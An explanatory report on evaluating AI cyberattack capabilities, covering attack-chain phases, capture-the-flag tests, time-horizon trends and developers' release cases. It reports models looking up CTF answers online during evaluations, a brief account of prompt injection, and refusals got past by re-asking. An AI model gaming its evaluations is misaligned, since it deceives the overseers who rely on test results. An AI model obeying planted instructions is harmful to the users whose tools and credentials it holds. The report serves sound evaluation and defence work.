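# Systematic evaluation of AI cyberattack capabilities and weaknesses: what ad hoc tests miss

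## What is being tested, and the charge that the testing is ad hoc

AI cyber evaluations test what an AI model can contribute to a cyberattack and how well AI systems resist attack themselves. Model developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests because they worry that AI could let less skilled people mount sophisticated attacks, let skilled attackers mount many more of them, or carry out attacks on its own. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind called much of this testing ad hoc.

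The phrase "capabilities and weaknesses" refers to what attacks an AI system can carry out, or help a person carry out, and how well the system itself withstands attack. Testers measure capability by giving the system a target and recording whether it breaks in. They measure weakness by attacking the system itself. For instance, they may place instructions in a web page or email that the system will read, and record whether it follows them. Text planted this way is called a prompt injection.

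*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, cites a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which a system built on GPT-4 followed planted instructions in roughly 24% of 1,054 cases. A higher figure on this benchmark would mean a weaker system, whereas a higher figure on a test of attacking skill means a more capable attacker. A system's weaknesses and its capabilities are connected in practice, because anyone who hijacks the system can use its tools and passwords. Most of the literature on cyber evaluations concerns AI as the attacker, and the emphasis here is the same.

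### The phases of an attack

The usual account of how a cyberattack unfolds is older than today's language models. It comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), which divided an intrusion into seven phases. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and focused on well-funded groups that attack the same organisations repeatedly over years. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine. Rodriguez and colleagues call the same sequence the Cyberattack Chain, and a plainer name is "attack chain". It is called a chain because an attacker has to get through every phase, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

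The theft of card data from the US retailer Target in late 2013 illustrates these phases, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) goes through them one by one. The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside analyses, so several steps remain unconfirmed. The thieves took some 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Most signs suggest that their methods were ordinary. A version of the malicious software (malware) they put on the tills was on sale in criminal forums for between $1,800 and $2,300, and a director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting". A Homeland Security official told Congress that the malware was "incredibly sophisticated", which suggests that people use the word "sophisticated" loosely.

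An attack begins with *reconnaissance*, in which the attacker researches and chooses whom to attack. The thieves may have learned about Target's suppliers from simple internet searches, which turned up pages Target had put online for its contractors, though it could have published less.

In *weaponization*, the attacker combines malware with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in a form that can reach the victim. Here the weapon was probably a PDF or Microsoft Office file, and it was meant for Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. In *delivery*, the attacker sends the weapon. The thieves emailed Fazio at least two months before the breach at Target began. The malware seems to have recorded Fazio's passwords, which got the thieves into Target's billing system for suppliers.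 Fazio relied on a free anti-malware product without real-time protection, and Target rarely asked small contractors for proof of identity beyond a password.

*Exploitation* is the moment the intruder's code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user was tricked into running it. On Target's tills, the malware copied card data from memory as customers paid. The thieves also installed a separate program on Target's servers to move the data out, and the company's detection software raised an urgent alert each time they installed a version of it. Target's security team did not act on the alerts and had not allowed the software to delete the malware automatically.

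In the *installation* phase, the attacker sets up lasting access, often through a backdoor, a hidden way back in. It is unclear how the thieves got from the billing system to the tills. One theory is that they used a default account in management software, in which case removing unneeded default accounts would have helped. In the *command and control* phase, the infected machines contact a server outside the network, through which the intruders can issue commands by hand. Nobody has established how the thieves did this, but they had access for over a month. Stricter filtering of outgoing connections might have cut them off.

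The attacker carries out the goal of the attack only in the last phase, *actions on objectives*. The thieves sent 11 gigabytes of data to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia, over about two weeks. They made the transfers between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide them among Target's busiest traffic. A list of approved destinations would have stopped the transfers. Target's executives told Congress that they learned of the breach when the Department of Justice contacted them.

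Real cases are less tidy than the scheme. The thieves in effect went through the chain twice, first against Fazio and then against Target, and the committee's staff had to judge where some steps belonged, listing the emails to Fazio under both reconnaissance and delivery. Still, the exercise shows how much of an attack lies outside the break-in itself. The public account of the Target case contains no zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker and therefore without a patch. Hutchins and colleagues thought defenders focused too much on zero-days, because an intruder who has a brand-new exploit but reuses old tools or servers in other phases can still be caught in those phases.

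The seven phases are broad, so "delivery" covers an infected email, a booby-trapped website and a USB stick, each of which calls for a different defence. ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is more detailed. MITRE (2026) describes it as a public knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques that is based on real-world observations and gives defenders a common language. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as gaining initial access or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. In ATT&CK's terms, the email to Fazio is a spearphishing attachment, and the later use of Fazio's password is the abuse of a valid account. A test designer can use the catalogue to mark which techniques the tasks exercise and which they leave out.

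The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). In April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so hiding from a defence and damaging it now count as separate aims (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Because ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, it can lag behind a new technology. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, objected that ATT&CK and similar frameworks were not built with AI-using attackers in mind. MITRE has since begun to fill that gap. Its October 2026 release added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

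### Models, agents and five kinds of test

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot scan a network or run a program. To test it as an attacker, researchers usually wrap it in a *harness* (many papers say "scaffolding"), software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and error handling. The model and its harness together make an *AI agent*, which acts in repeated steps towards a goal.

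Rodriguez and colleagues used a typical set-up. A controller program, or harness, gave the model a description of the task, ran the model's commands on the test machine, and returned the output so that the model could decide what to do next. Each test ended when the model succeeded or had used 30 turns, with one command per turn. The researchers ran the tests with two harnesses, their own and one from the company that had written the tasks, to check that the results held up. Any score from such a test depends on the harness and the turn limit as well as the model.

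Rodriguez and colleagues list five kinds of evaluation:

- *Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks* are self-contained security puzzles, which the model solves by finding a hidden string called a flag. They are the most common way of testing a model's attacking skills, though their simplified settings leave out much of a real attack.
- *Knowledge benchmarks* ask questions about attack methods, either multiple-choice or open-ended, and another model sometimes grades the open answers. They are easy to run in bulk. It is much harder to write questions that a model cannot answer from memory.
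- *Uplift studies* measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Here the person does the attacking and the AI assists.
- *Cyber range exercises* put an agent into a simulated network of several machines, where it has to plan and link a number of steps.
- *Forecasting studies* try to predict what a model would change in practice, for instance how much cheaper or more frequent attacks would become.

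Tests of what a model knows, what it can do alone, and how much it helps a human attacker measure different things. A model could know a great deal about intrusions and still fail to complete one, because a single mistyped option can break a long sequence of commands. But a model that fails when working alone might still save a competent human attacker a week.

### The charge

Rodriguez and colleagues call much of the testing ad hoc for two reasons. It does not cover the phases of an attack systematically, and it does not help defenders decide which defences to build.

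They argue that the usual methods do not cover every phase of an attack. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities gets much of the attention, while reconnaissance, evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping access over time) get less. Flynn and colleagues, three of the same researchers, repeated the point about evasion and persistence a few weeks later and added that AI may be particularly effective in those areas.

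The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, shows why the omission could matter. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. A week later, The Irish Times reported from PwC's timeline, the criminals set up a way into that computer that would survive a restart. On 14 May they set off their ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. In the eight weeks between the spreadsheet and the ransomware, they took over powerful accounts, copied data and spread into hospital networks. Security software and hospital staff detected some of this activity, but the HSE did not open an investigation. PwC judged that the criminals had used "relatively well-known techniques". A test that stopped once the attacker controlled the first computer would have covered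 only the first day of this attack.

Attackers had also begun trying AI for much more than breaking into systems. Google's records of attempted misuse include people who used AI to research published vulnerabilities, write more persuasive fraudulent business emails and pick out sensitive documents from large stores of files. These records show where attackers expected AI to help, but not that it made any attack succeed.

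The complaint about use is that test results do not help defenders decide what to do. Suppose a model scores highly on CTF tasks in reverse engineering, the work of figuring out how a program functions without its source code. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company cannot tell from the score whether to buy protection against reverse engineering or rewrite its incident response plan. In their view, the missing information is cost. Some parts of an attack have always been slow and expensive, which keeps most people out. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. If AI did much of that work, attackers with less money could afford attacks that are now beyond them. Defenders would want to know which phase had become cheaper, and they cannot learn that from a success rate on a set of puzzles.

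The charge is narrower than "ad hoc" suggests. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that existing tests give valuable data about a model's raw skills, but they object to the gaps between the tests and to the missing step from a result to a decision. They were also arguing for their own framework, which measures how AI changes the cost of each phase of an attack, and their criticism describes the tests that existed in early 2025.

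Siddik's July 2026 review notes that benchmark scores are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in the kind of task they set, the harness around the model and what they count as success. A higher score on one benchmark therefore does not show that an agent is more dangerous than one with a lower score on another, and better coverage would not change this. In ExploitGym, an agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and must build a working exploit. The best result that Siddik lists is 157 out of 898, or about 17%. The UK institute reported that success on its apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from roughly 10% to 50% over two years. The research organisation METR uses a time horizon as its headline measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It applies to software work in general. Siddik treats the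 three as separate pieces of evidence and declines to merge them into one trend or to estimate the likelihood of real incidents from them.

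## What isolated tasks measure and what they leave out

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks supply much of the evidence developers cite to argue that a model is safe to release. Each task tests a small part of attacking skill in a sealed environment, so the usefulness of a score depends on how closely that part relates to a real attack. Researchers call this *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want to measure.

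### From prompt to flag

The AI company Reflection tested Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on 50 CTF tasks from the security-testing company Irregular. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how a run works. If the task involves a small web service with a deliberately planted vulnerability, for example, the test platform starts a fresh machine with standard security tools and no internet access, and a second machine that runs the service. The model receives a prompt with the service's address and an instruction to recover the flag. In a "white-box" task the model can also read the source code or study the program file, whereas in a "black-box" task it has to work out how the service behaves by probing it.

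The model then types a command, reads the output and types another. It might read the code, notice that the program relies on data that a user can change, and write a short script to test the idea. If the script fails, the model has to work out whether the fault is in the idea or only in the script. Once it has the flag, it submits the string and the platform checks for an exact match. There is no partial credit, so a model that finds the flaw but uses up its 1,000 commands before exploiting it scores zero, just like a model that never found it.

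Solving a task is good evidence of some skills. Unless it cheated, the model understood unfamiliar software, correctly identified a flaw in it, wrote a working exploit, and kept going through errors. No human or AI judge has to decide whether the answer was good enough.

The task designers have already made several decisions that a real attacker would have to make. They chose the target and in effect told the model in the prompt that a way in existed. Someone attacking a real company has no such guarantee and can spend a long time on software with no usable flaw.

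Nobody watches the test machine, so the model can send hundreds of clumsy requests without setting off an alarm. The criminals who attacked Ireland's health service had to keep their access for eight weeks, whereas a model attacking a CTF machine needs access only until the run ends. Mistakes also matter less in a CTF, because the damage stays inside one task and testers often allow several fresh attempts. On a company's network, a crashed server might alert the staff or close off the intruder's only route, and solving a CTF task doesn't show whether the model could recover from that.

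### Missing phases

Developers acknowledge many of these gaps. Reflection says its CTF suite does not test persistence, finding new vulnerabilities at scale, or operations against hardened real-world targets. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on the risks of a model that writes and reasons about code, lists long attack chains, cloud systems and "deception-aware behavior" as under-represented in its tests. These gaps overlap with the complaint Rodriguez and colleagues made in early 2025.

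Some suites do include evasion, and their results suggest that leaving it out can considerably change how capable a model appears. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on isolated tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Without the evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra would have had a perfect score, and the suite would not have shown the one area where it had hardly improved on the earlier model. Flynn and colleagues had suggested that AI might be particularly effective at evasion. This result suggests otherwise, though the suite had only 22 tasks across the three areas and Irregular does not explain why the evasion score barely changed.

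Isolated tasks can also rank models differently than longer tests do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks. In a simulated company network, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models on cyber tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

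### Memorised and borrowed answers

A model can sometimes produce a flag without the skill the task is supposed to test. One cause is *contamination*, where the task or its solution was in the model's training data and the model memorized it. The risk is greatest for public benchmarks such as Cybench, whose 40 professional-level tasks come from past hacking competitions, because people publish walkthroughs of competition tasks.

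A score alone makes it hard to tell how much a model relied on solutions it saw in training. Meta's team ran four models on the public Cybench tasks and on 12 private tasks that involved exploiting compiled programs. The models solved 17.5% to 27.5% of the public tasks and 8.3% to 16.7% of the private ones. Contamination would produce a gap like this, but so would harder private tasks, and the private tasks covered only one kind of skill.

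Models can also look answers up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of past tests and found that models had used the internet to get walkthroughs and answers for CTF tasks. According to the blog summary of its July 2026 work on cheating, AISI found such behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. This kind of review is better at detecting lookups than recall, because a web search appears in the transcript, while a model that remembers a solution may just seem to have had a good idea early on.

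The usual remedy for memorisation is to keep the tasks private. Reflection argues that memorised solutions cannot explain a strong performance on Irregular's challenges, because Irregular does not publish them. This seems right for complete solutions, but a private task can still resemble many published ones, and Reflection itself describes Beam as good at "standard, known-pattern exploitation".

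### Clues in the task statement

The wording of a task can matter as much as its content. In a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which Siddik recounts, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical known vulnerabilities when the prompt included their published descriptions, and 7% without them. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between them shows how much the descriptions helped. Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, and the descriptions gave GPT-4 most of what it needed to find the flaws.

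Both numbers could be useful to a defender. The 87% is relevant to an attacker who reads about a newly published flaw and races to exploit it before companies install the patch. The 7% is closer to the situation of an attacker who knows that some software is vulnerable but not how. An ordinary CTF task falls between the two, because it rarely describes the flaw but does guarantee that one exists. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the task statement.

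Testers sometimes give models information on purpose. Meta's team tested models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. They told each model which types of vulnerability were present and which steps to complete. When a model failed a step, they gave it the correct result and let it try the next one. Code World Model completed an average of 41% of the steps. Neither it nor the three models it was compared with fully broke into any machine. Because the models had so much help, their failures are more informative than successes would have been. A success would have shown little about whether a model could attack on its own.

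### AISI's suite and its time horizons

A test can also reach *saturation*, where every model scores near 100% and the scores no longer show differences between models or further progress.

AISI's collection of isolated tasks is among the best documented, and by 2026 parts of it had saturated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's findings, describes 95 CTF tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI ties the levels to human experience: "technical non-expert" (a technical background but little security knowledge), "apprentice" (one to three years in the field), "practitioner" (three to ten years) and "expert" (more than ten years). The harder tasks, which AISI built with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, include reverse engineering, attacks on cryptography, exploits for memory flaws and the unpacking of disguised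 malware.

Leading models have fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. At the expert level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. The older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.4% and 48.6%. AISI said the difference between the top two was within the margin of error, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better attacker. The expert level also has few tasks. In July, AISI compared open and closed models on a 70-task subset. Only eight of those tasks were expert-level, and each model had five attempts at each. On a set that size, one extra success raises the average success rate by 2.5 points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

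Success rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. To get a measure with more meaning outside the suite, AISI converts its results into a time horizon, as METR does for software work. Each task has an estimate of how long an expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Researchers who use this approach generally fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer, for example

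p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time *t*, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. With *h* at one hour and *b* at 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so the two should never be compared directly.

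AISI mainly reports the 80% horizon. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would expect the model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has the same token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt).

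AISI fitted a trend to the best models over time and estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth per year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

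To check whether any single model was driving the result, AISI left out one model at a time. Its estimate of the doubling time from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers' data give similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. A Lyptus Research study that tested ten professional security experts found a doubling time for offensive cyber tasks of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

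This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence about what the horizon represents. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, revisited his earlier estimate of a five-month doubling time and noted that all his data on longer tasks came from CTF competitions, which he called a narrow slice of real offensive work. AISI likewise says that its suite covers only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks. A 12-hour puzzle and a 12-hour intrusion take an expert the same time, but the intruder also has to avoid being caught, so a trend measured on puzzles may not hold for intrusions.

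The suite has too few long tasks to locate the horizons of the strongest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI can locate a horizon only if a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and these models' success rates had hardly begun to fall even on the longest tasks. The data therefore set a rough lower limit on the horizon but provide very little information about the upper limit.

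AISI capped these models at 2.5 million tokens per task, partly so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI calls the cap relatively low, and it allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks. The published horizons measure what models can do with a small token budget and a simple harness, and AISI says they understate the models' capabilities.

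AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of cyber time horizons as of 25 November 2026. In the July comparison, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched the leading closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels of the 70-task subset, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. Isolated tasks still work for comparing open-weight and closed models because the models in question had not yet reached the ceiling.

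Longer tests now distinguish the leading closed models better than isolated tasks do. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios, separated GPT-6 Astra (59%) from GPT-5.6 Sol (27%) much more clearly than Irregular's isolated tasks did. Irregular's tests on real software, FrontierCyber, also separated them much more clearly.

### What developers conclude from the scores

Meta and Reflection both used CTF results to help justify releasing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. Under its framework, Meta wants to rule out two outcomes. One is an automated end-to-end break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The other is automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Meta's team tested skills that a model would need for these outcomes, but did not test either outcome directly. They compared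 Code World Model with three open-weight models from 2025. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every task, and a single success counted as a solve.

| Model | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Hack The Box machines fully broken into (of 10) | Private exploit tasks solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 0 | 1 |

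The models also took a multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, at 70.5%, but solved the fewest Cybench tasks, which supports the idea that knowing about attacks and carrying them out are separate abilities.

Meta's team concluded that Code World Model was about as capable as the other models or less so, and rated its risk "moderate". They argued that one more such model changes little if anyone can already download something equally capable. The report came out in May 2026 but used a 2025 baseline, which makes the argument more cautious, because newer open models would probably have been stronger and Code World Model would have added even less by comparison. The report goes wrong where it generalises from these four models to the limits of "current frontier LLMs". That same month, AISI described models that had solved nearly everything in its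 own suite.

Reflection published a similar case for Beam in November 2026. Of Irregular's 50 tasks, 40 tested individual skills and ten were long scenarios from CyScenarioBench. The two best models in Reflection's comparison solved 31, and the others solved between 6 and 30. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks and about half of the 21 medium ones, and it failed the single expert task. Reflection says that Beam "reliably" handles routine exploitation, which is generous given that it failed five easy tasks. Reflection concluded that Beam was in line with comparable open-weight models and rated its cyber risk "Limited", the rating for models that do not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

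Beam solved fewer easy tasks than most models, which solved all or nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. On Cybench, three of Meta's four models also did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Cybench bases its difficulty labels on how quickly human competitors solved each task, and what is hard for people is not always hard for a model. Developers should therefore be careful about inferring from failures on "hard" tasks that a model has reached a clear limit.

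Reflection relies on that inference to some extent. It concedes that a better harness would probably raise Beam's scores, since the one it used was not tuned for security work, and that CTF tasks are at best a proxy for real operations. It argues that neither point changes the overall picture, because success drops so sharply between medium and hard tasks. It also considers the harness unlikely to explain why most of the long scenarios went unsolved. That may be right, but memory and error handling probably matter most in long scenarios, and only a rerun with a better harness could settle the question.

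Comparing each new model with those already available has a further weakness. Every model that passes joins the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could each add very little but together greatly increase the capability that anyone can download.

### When failure is still evidence

Isolated tasks are relatively cheap. In AISI's July comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on tasks that it and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, compared with roughly $85 for one full-length run in a simulated network. A tester can also reset the machine and repeat the task as often as needed, and nobody has to grade the answers.

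Failures on isolated tasks are also easier to diagnose. Meta's team could see that the models failed on the private exploit tasks by losing track of long sequences, guessing when they should have used debugging tools, and not getting beyond well-documented techniques. By contrast, when a model stalls partway through a simulated network, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the security skill or could not keep a long plan going.

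For some years, failing these tasks was also good evidence that a model was not dangerous. A model that cannot exploit one planted flaw, even with the right tools and no defender, is unlikely to break into a defended company on its own. In November 2024, AISI published a template for using this kind of "inability" argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

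The argument holds only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. AISI notes that until recently a larger token budget rarely changed the result, because models soon lost track of what they were doing, so failure on a small budget usually predicted failure on a large one. But GPT-5.5 fell short on one of AISI's six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap, then solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap changed both how difficult a task agents could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to be improving.

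A test can also understate a model's ability if the model doesn't attempt the task. On some Cybench tasks, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice on solving the puzzle but did not carry it out, and Meta's team thought this might partly explain why the model solved none of the hard tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. An attacker can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Meta's team did not test this because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

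Even when a test is fair, a model's failure is evidence only about the skill that the task required. Reflection calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because a model that cannot write an exploit might still help someone write a phishing email that steals a password. The hackers who breached Target got in with a supplier's password.

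We can still infer that a model is incapable if it fails both easy and hard tasks over many attempts, with hints and a budget large enough that more effort wouldn't help. Code World Model comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It broke into none of the ten practice machines, even when Meta's team supplied the answer to each step it failed, and the team had set the 15-minute limit after seeing that successful attempts usually finished well before then. This is decent evidence that the model, as released and with basic tools, could not carry out a whole attack alone. It is harder to conclude this about Beam, which solved about half of the medium tasks and some of the hard ones. The case for releasing Beam rests much more on what other open models could already do.

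## How test designers choose which attacks and phases to measure

ATT&CK lists hundreds of techniques, and attackers can combine them in far more ways than anyone could test, so test designers have to choose. Rodriguez and colleagues propose choosing in two stages. First they collect a small set of attack types to represent the range of real attacks. Then they work out which phases of those attacks take the most resources, because help from AI would change those phases the most.

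### The basket of attacks

The idea for the first stage comes from inflation statistics. A statistics office can't track every price in the economy, so it tracks the cost of a basket of goods that households typically buy. Rodriguez and colleagues want a "basket" of attacks whose cost they can track in the same way as models improve.

Their most unusual source is a catalogue of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also used incident data from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' public database of significant cyber incidents, and security companies' published accounts of attacks. They consulted experts in industry and academia.

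Each of the 12,000 entries is an attempt to use AI, not necessarily an attack, and many of the examples that Rodriguez and colleagues give are small. People asked for help with generating fake company profiles, adding encryption to malicious code, and installing an Outlook plug-in without the user noticing. One example concerns routing rules in Ruby on Rails, a common tool for building websites, and an ordinary web developer could have asked the same thing.

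Rodriguez and colleagues then selected seven attack types based on how often each occurs in real incidents, how much harm it does (lost money, disrupted services, damaged reputations, exposure of sensitive data), and how much they expected attackers to gain from AI. For six of the seven, they also list the steps that have traditionally held attackers back.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | What has held attackers back |
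|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people with deceptive messages | Researching the target, preparing the malicious file or link, getting it to the target |
| Malware | Runs malicious software, including ransomware, on the victim's machines | Writing it, avoiding detection, delivering it, keeping it in place, communicating with it covertly |
| Denial-of-service | Overwhelms a service so that nobody can use it | Generating enough traffic, getting past filters, keeping the attack going, staying anonymous |
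| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts or alters communication between two parties | Getting between them, dealing with encryption, analysing traffic as it passes, staying unnoticed |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | Finding a vulnerable field, getting past web firewalls, handling the complicated cases |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code in a website that then runs in visitors' browsers | None listed |
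| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | Finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, using it before a patch exists, keeping it secret, choosing targets |

The seven types classify attacks by different features. Phishing is a way in, malware is a tool, denial of service is a result, and "zero-day" describes whether the software's maker knew about the flaw. Many real attacks therefore fall under several types. The Target theft would count as both phishing and malware. Rodriguez and colleagues give the 2024 ransomware attack on the mortgage lender loanDepot as an example of phishing, although ransomware belongs to their malware category. This overlap does little harm if the list is only a reminder of what to cover, but averaging results over the seven types would count some skills more than once.

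Rodriguez and colleagues say that a basket should represent supply chain attacks, in which the intruder reaches victims through a supplier they trust, but these attacks are not among the seven types. Cross-site scripting is one of the seven, but they list no bottlenecks for it and leave it out of their chart of where AI might cut costs.

### Putting numbers on the bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a phase where the attacker faces serious obstacles, which also gives the defender a better opportunity to stop the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues consider how much time, labour and expertise a phase takes, and how difficult it is to repeat against more targets. The lists in the table are judgements about where these demands are high. To get figures, the researchers surveyed ten of Google's offensive-security experts, who attack computer systems for a living to find weaknesses.

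The experts estimated how many days of work each phase of thirteen historical attacks would have taken one expert of median skill without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. They set the threshold for a bottleneck at 10% of the attack's total cost.

Every phase has the same daily rate, so converting to dollars doesn't affect which phases are bottlenecks. Halving the rate would halve the cost of the attack but leave each phase's share unchanged. The threshold does affect which phases count as bottlenecks. If AI made a phase free, the attacker would save only that phase's share of the cost, so AI help with a phase below the 10% threshold can't make the attack more than 10% cheaper. The threshold is generous, since an attack with costs spread evenly over the seven phases would have about 14% in each, and all seven would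 be bottlenecks.

On average, weaponization took the largest share, 35.94%, followed by reconnaissance at 19.20%. Installation took only 3.20%, and the other four phases shared about 42%. These averages appear to cover all thirteen attacks, because they add up to roughly 100% and four of the seven are below 10%, which would be impossible if each average included only the attacks where that phase was a bottleneck. The exact sum is 100.46%, and rounding to two decimal places can't explain the excess, so there is probably a small error. It's too small to affect the ranking, and the second decimal place isn't meaningful in a survey of expert guesses.

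Suppose an attack would take 100 human-days, or about $200,000, split among the phases according to the average shares. A model that halved the work of weaponization would save 18 days, while one that did all of the installation work would save about three. A defender or test designer with limited time would reasonably look at weaponization first.

The outlier among the thirteen was the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020. The intruders hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed it. With only thirteen cases, one outlier can noticeably shift an average. If one attack's share for some phase is 65 percentage points higher than in the other twelve, it raises the average by five points. Medians, or averages with and without SolarWinds, would describe a typical attack more reliably.

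### Doubts about the estimates

All ten experts work for the same company. They probably know attack techniques very well, but they may share habits and assumptions about how long things take, and adding more colleagues would not remove a shared bias. They also could not look up the actual times, because only the attackers know how long they spent preparing.

Two experts reviewed seven of the attacks, while the other six had a single primary reviewer. Where there was only one reviewer, nobody can tell whether an unusual estimate reflects the attack or the reviewer. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one kind of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts per year, than about probabilities. Human-days are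 also a quantity, but the DeepMind survey limits the problem by using shares, because a reviewer who doubles every estimate gets the same shares as one who doesn't. A reviewer who overrates the difficulty of one phase still distorts the result.

The choice of attacks is a bigger problem, because Rodriguez and colleagues picked attacks with exceptional impact, which may have needed far more preparation than common crime does. The malware on Target's tills, for instance, sold for about the price of one day's work at the survey's rate. Criminals who buy their tools spend little on weaponization, and those who write their own can reuse them against many victims. For both groups, the expensive part of an attack could be finding victims or turning stolen data into money. The 35.94% is therefore best read as an estimate for major operations that build many of their own tools.

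The survey's thirteen cases also fall into different groups from the seven types in the basket, so it would be a mistake to assume from the averages that weaponization makes up a third of the cost of, say, SQL injection.

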